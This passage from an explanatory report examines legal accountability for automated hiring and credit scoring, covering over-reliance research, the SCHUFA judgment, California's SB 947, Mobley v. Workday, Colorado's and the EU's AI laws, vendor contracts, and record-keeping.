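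An explanation might help a reviewer spot a bad recommendation, or it might make the recommendation more persuasive. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but conclude that the effect often depends on the type of explanation.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied a task similar to reading CVs. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with help from a model that highlighted the words behind its recommendation. When the highlighted words were plainly about gender, participants overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, participants accepted more of the model's stereotyped mistakes. The explanations changed how much people relied on the model, but did not help them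 tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

This is a serious weakness in hiring and lending, where proxies often look relevant. A reviewer might object to an explanation that mentioned the word "women's" but accept one that mentioned a career break.

Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to verify. Similarly, hiring software could link to the line in the CV where it found "one year of experience", so that the recruiter could see the misread date in seconds. Recruiters have no such quick way to check a prediction that someone will perform well next year.

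Another approach is to make reviewers commit to their own view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs such as asking for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone. Participants least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This approach would also save an employer less time, since somebody would have to assess each application unaided.

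### When a score counts as the decision

A law that applies only to fully automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer who changes nothing. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in its *SCHUFA Holding* judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide the data it held and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

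The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. SCHUFA's reading would have left applicants with little protection, because the bureau would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the bureau calculated the score.

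A bureau in SCHUFA's position must therefore rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The ruling also widens the right to an explanation that CK relied on in the Austrian case, since that right covers the same kind of decision.

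The Court did not say how much reliance is "strong". A lender whose staff followed the score in 99 cases out of 100 would find it hard to argue that they had made their own decisions, so its record of overrides could be important evidence.

### California's SB 947

California has gone further by banning some decisions made by software alone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). He had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, partly because he thought its restrictions on AI tools were too broad, according to HR Dive. Unions sponsored the new bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

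From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, wrote before the signing that no other US state had such a ban. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate its output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) sets out what follows:

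- If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker.
- The employer must tell the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result, and must name someone to contact.
- The worker can ask for a description of the personal data that the system used.
- The state's Labor Commissioner can seek remedies such as reinstatement, and a violation may bring a $500 civil penalty.

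The final law is weaker than the original proposal. Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* when he introduced the bill. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes a duty to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever a system's output assisted a decision. The version that passed requires corroboration only when the employer relies primarily on the system, and the reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other relevant information.

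A reviewer's choice of evidence matters when the data are wrong. D.K., the Deaf worker in the complaint against Intuit, alleged that its scoring software had mistranscribed her calls. A reviewer who compared such a score with the software's own transcript would find that they agreed, and would have to listen to the call to find the mistake. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes a call handler with a hoarse voice who has struggled with software that scores her empathy. A reviewer would have to judge her calls afresh, because even an accurate transcript would not reveal the problem.

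SB 947's requirement for human review does not cover hiring or promotion. Its use of the word "primarily" also leaves room for argument, as does New York City's test of whether a tool outweighs other factors. An employer could say that a manager's opinion counted for more than the score, even if the manager formed that opinion after seeing the score.

### Testing whether review works

Reviewers may agree with a system because it is good or because they are not checking it. An employer can find out which by hiding the recommendation from reviewers for a random sample of cases. If they agree with the system 98% of the time when they see its recommendation and 75% when they do not, much of the agreement comes from seeing the recommendation. The employer can also add a few invented applications with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. To detect biased overrides, it can compare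 how often reviewers overturn favourable and unfavourable recommendations in each group, then check how the people whose unfavourable recommendations were overturned later fared.

A review that passes these tests is a check on the system, at least for the kinds of error tested. A reviewer given 400 files to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. When a bad decision comes to light, the employer can blame the reviewer who approved it, whatever the employer's own legal liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system they had little power to control. To avoid this, an employer has to give reviewers fewer files or stop describing the approvals as human decisions.

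## Who is legally answerable: vendors, employers and lenders

A recruiter who approves a biased recommendation may take the blame at work, but is unlikely to be a defendant. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states has held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the federal age discrimination law. A rejected applicant therefore has to sue an organisation. If the employer bought the software from a vendor, she could sue either or both.

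### Evidence split between two companies

Proving or disproving discrimination usually requires evidence from both the vendor and the employer. The vendor has the model, its training data and the record of how the model changed, while the employer has the applications, the cut-off, and records of recruiters' overrides and of how the people it hired later performed.

Suppose 40 small employers use the same tool, and each has 25 applicants from group A and 25 from group B. At every employer, the tool advances ten people from group A and seven from group B. The impact ratio is 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be chance, so no single employer has much evidence of a problem. Across all 40, the tool advances 400 of 1,000 people from group A and 280 of 1,000 from group B, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Only the vendor is well placed to combine these figures,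 and it can't do so unless the employers tell it their applicants' race or sex.

The vendor cannot tell whether its scores predict good work without the employers' performance records. An employer can measure the gap between groups in its own hiring, but it cannot easily tell whether the cause is the model, the settings it chose or the mix of applicants. The applicant has none of this information when she decides whether to sue.

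### Can a vendor be liable for discrimination?

An employer that hands recruitment to another company is still bound by discrimination law. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the other company is also liable. Derek Mobley filed the case in a federal court in California on 21 February 2023 against Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications.

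*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), the order that allowed the case to proceed, sets out the allegations. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and received no offers. His CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and that line is a proxy for his race, sex and age. He applied for one job at 12:55 am and received a rejection within an hour.

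The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted one of his theories of liability, that Workday acted as an agent of employers. The federal laws on job discrimination define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in those decisions and did not just apply criteria that employers had set.

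Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Lin replied with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers do not know that it does this. If the vendor could not be the employers' agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge in Mobley v. Workday rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since the company did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those based on disparate impact. The EEOC had supported Mobley in opposing dismissal, before the federal government retreated from the disparate-impact doctrine.

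The distinction between taking part in a decision and applying an employer's criteria could lead a vendor to lower its legal risk by leaving more settings to its customers, who often know less about how those settings affect different groups.

### From one applicant to a nationwide case

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the threshold for this provisional approval as low, because Mobley had to show only that a common policy plausibly affected everyone in the group. He pointed to the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the court accepted this even though the applicants had sought different jobs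 at companies that might have used the software differently.

Workday had also bought HiredScore, another maker of screening software. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2025 the court ruled that the case included applicants scored by HiredScore's features, and left arguments about differences between the products for later.

The age claim faces a further legal obstacle. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin ruled that applicants can, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. A later appeal could still end the age claim without any court examining the software.

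### How far California law reaches

Mobley and three other plaintiffs also rely on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and on 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss those claims. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) emphasises their national scope, but the ruling concerns Workday's own conduct and does not put every employer that uses the software under California law.

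*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains the reasoning. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, controlled and operated its tools from its California headquarters, and that the screening and rejections originated there. If so, the wrongful conduct took place in California, wherever the applicant lived. Lin also relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. The plaintiffs therefore do not first have to prove that Workday's customers broke the law.

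Workday did not dispute the allegations about its headquarters at this stage, according to HR Dive, though it could contest them at trial. The location of the conduct matters. Bloomberg Law's *Workday Mostly Beats Former Employee’s Bias, Retaliation Lawsuit* (2025) reports that, in a different case, another judge dismissed California claims by a Workday lawyer who had worked from home in Maryland, because he had not connected the alleged discrimination to California. A vendor that built and ran its software in Texas might also fall outside the California Act when it screened applicants for jobs outside California.

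The June order also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a disability claim. She alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add either one.

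### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far concern whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and who may join the case.

A hundred rejections can make a claim plausible but do not prove it. An applicant with a 3% chance of an offer at each job, independent of the others, would have about a 5% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. So many people apply through Workday that many would have such a record even if the software were fair. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need figures for groups of applicants.

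The plaintiffs suing Workday have not been able to obtain the company's own tests for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the test data, partly because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Privilege also gives a vendor a reason to withhold results from its customers, since sharing them with outsiders can end the protection.

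On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action, which would normally include everyone in the class without requiring them to sign up. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce past bias. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

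Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its main arguments:

- Two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that the software scored most of the people in the collective.
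- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday had to hand over did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail with or without a scoring tool. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. A few people's rejections therefore cannot show a moderate difference between the two sets of employers. The same comparison also undermines any inference that the software must have caused those rejections.

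The missing age data is a more serious problem. If nobody can match scores to ages, the plaintiffs will struggle to show a disparate impact on older applicants, even if the software caused one. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Lenders and the companies that supply scores

In US consumer credit, the main duties fall on the lender. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score it bought must give the applicant accurate reasons, even if the vendor keeps the model secret. Banking regulators also hold a bank responsible for work it outsources.

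A borrower may find it harder to sue the vendor. Regulation B applies to those who regularly take part in credit decisions, and a company that supplies only a score can argue that it does not take part in them. EU data protection law reaches further, because under the *SCHUFA* judgment the credit bureau itself can be responsible for an automated decision.

### Colorado's two laws

A lawsuit usually starts after someone has lost a job or a loan, and only if that person suspects discrimination. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed duties before then, requiring vendors and deployers of systems used in important decisions, including hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' impact, and only the state's attorney general could have enforced the Act.

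The argument for such a duty is that companies can test a system for group patterns that applicants cannot see. The duty also covered both the vendor and the deployer, so neither could leave all the work to the other. Businesses objected to the cost and to the uncertainty about how much care was reasonable. Governor Jared Polis shared some of these concerns when he signed the bill and criticised it for regulating results regardless of intent.

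In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing that it violated developers' freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the Act violated equal protection, partly because it pushed companies to avoid unequal results while exempting some efforts to increase diversity.

Legislators had already postponed the Act to June 2026, and they repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination but keeps requirements for notice, explanation, records and human review. The repeal removed the duty at the centre of the lawsuit, although a company could still argue that the required notices compel speech.

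The best argument for the new law is that an employer can easily tell whether it has sent a notice, but might learn only in court whether it had taken reasonable care. The law's weakness is that the retail chain in the earlier example could send every notice correctly while its tool had an impact ratio of 0.72. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws would still apply, but someone would have to find the pattern and bring a claim. The new law's records could help if an investigator or a court can obtain them.

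### The EU's duties and their new date

The EU's AI Act also imposes duties before harm occurs, and divides them between vendors and deployers. It classes most systems for recruitment, staff management and assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Vendors must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the design, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. Lenders must also assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, a duty most private employers do not have.

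A deployer can take on the vendor's duties by substantially changing a system, selling it under its own name or giving it a new high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that prompts a general-purpose chat model to rank CVs may have created a high-risk system if the model's developer did not supply it for hiring. The employer would then be responsible for the system's design, even though it knows little about how the model was trained.

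These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing what was expected. Civil society groups objected that employers and lenders already use these systems and that people need protection now. The Act generally exempts privately used systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay gives vendors 16 more months to sell systems that may remain exempt.

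Even when the duties apply, most vendors of hiring and credit systems will assess their own compliance. Supporters say this limits costs, but the vendor also has the most to gain from a favourable result. Authorities can impose fines, but the Act does not give a rejected applicant a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove causation, then withdrew it in 2025.

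Applicants must therefore rely mainly on equality and data protection law. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But a court could consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether there were signs of discrimination. A court could treat an employer's silence about its software the same way.

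### Contracts that shift the cost

A contract between a vendor and a deployer can decide who ultimately pays for a successful claim, but it cannot take away an applicant's right to sue either of them. The most direct term is an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. Vendors often cap their liability under this promise and may exclude losses caused by the deployer's settings.

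Suppose an employer pays $60,000 a year for a screening tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The employer then settles a discrimination claim for $2 million. Even if the model caused the whole problem, the employer recovers at most $60,000 and bears the other $1.94 million. An uncapped indemnity from the employer would require it to cover the vendor's losses, and could leave the vendor with little financial reason to fix its model.

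In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII had no federal right to make unions that shared responsibility contribute to the cost. By the same reasoning, an employer that pays damages for a faulty tool may recover nothing from the vendor unless their contract or state law provides for it.

Contract terms that give an employer access to evidence may be more useful than an indemnity. An employer can require the vendor to help with bias tests, announce changes to the model, keep old versions and supply records in a dispute. Small employers may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is an argument for requiring them by law.

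### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

To reconstruct a refusal, an outsider needs to know what the system received, what it produced and what people did next. No single company usually has all the records:

| Record | Usual holder | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original application | Deployer | Did the software misread it? |
| Extracted inputs, model version and settings | Vendor | Would the same application get the same score? |
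| Score or rank, with the time | Either | Did the tool score this person before the rejection? |
| Cut-off and number of places | Deployer | Did the score decide the outcome? |
| What the reviewer saw and changed | Deployer | Did a person make a real decision? |
| Results for other applicants, by group | Split | Was there a wider pattern? |
| Later performance or repayment | Deployer | Did the score predict anything useful? |

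The information in the third row could have settled one of the main disputes in *Mobley*, over which applicants the software scored. Both companies also need to use the same reference number for each application, or an investigator may not be able to match their records.

When a language model produces a score, the deployer or vendor should save the exact prompt and reply, because running the model again may give a different score. If another company hosts the model and later retires it, running it again may be impossible.

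Retention periods vary widely. US rules have generally required private employers to keep hiring records for one year and consumer lenders to keep applications for 25 months. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. The classes proposed in *Mobley* cover six years of applications, so a company that kept only six months of logs could not reconstruct most of those decisions.

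Keeping all records for longer would create privacy risks, especially where the records include data on health or ethnicity. A company can reduce these risks by deleting records on a fixed schedule, but it should stop deleting them as soon as it expects a legal claim.
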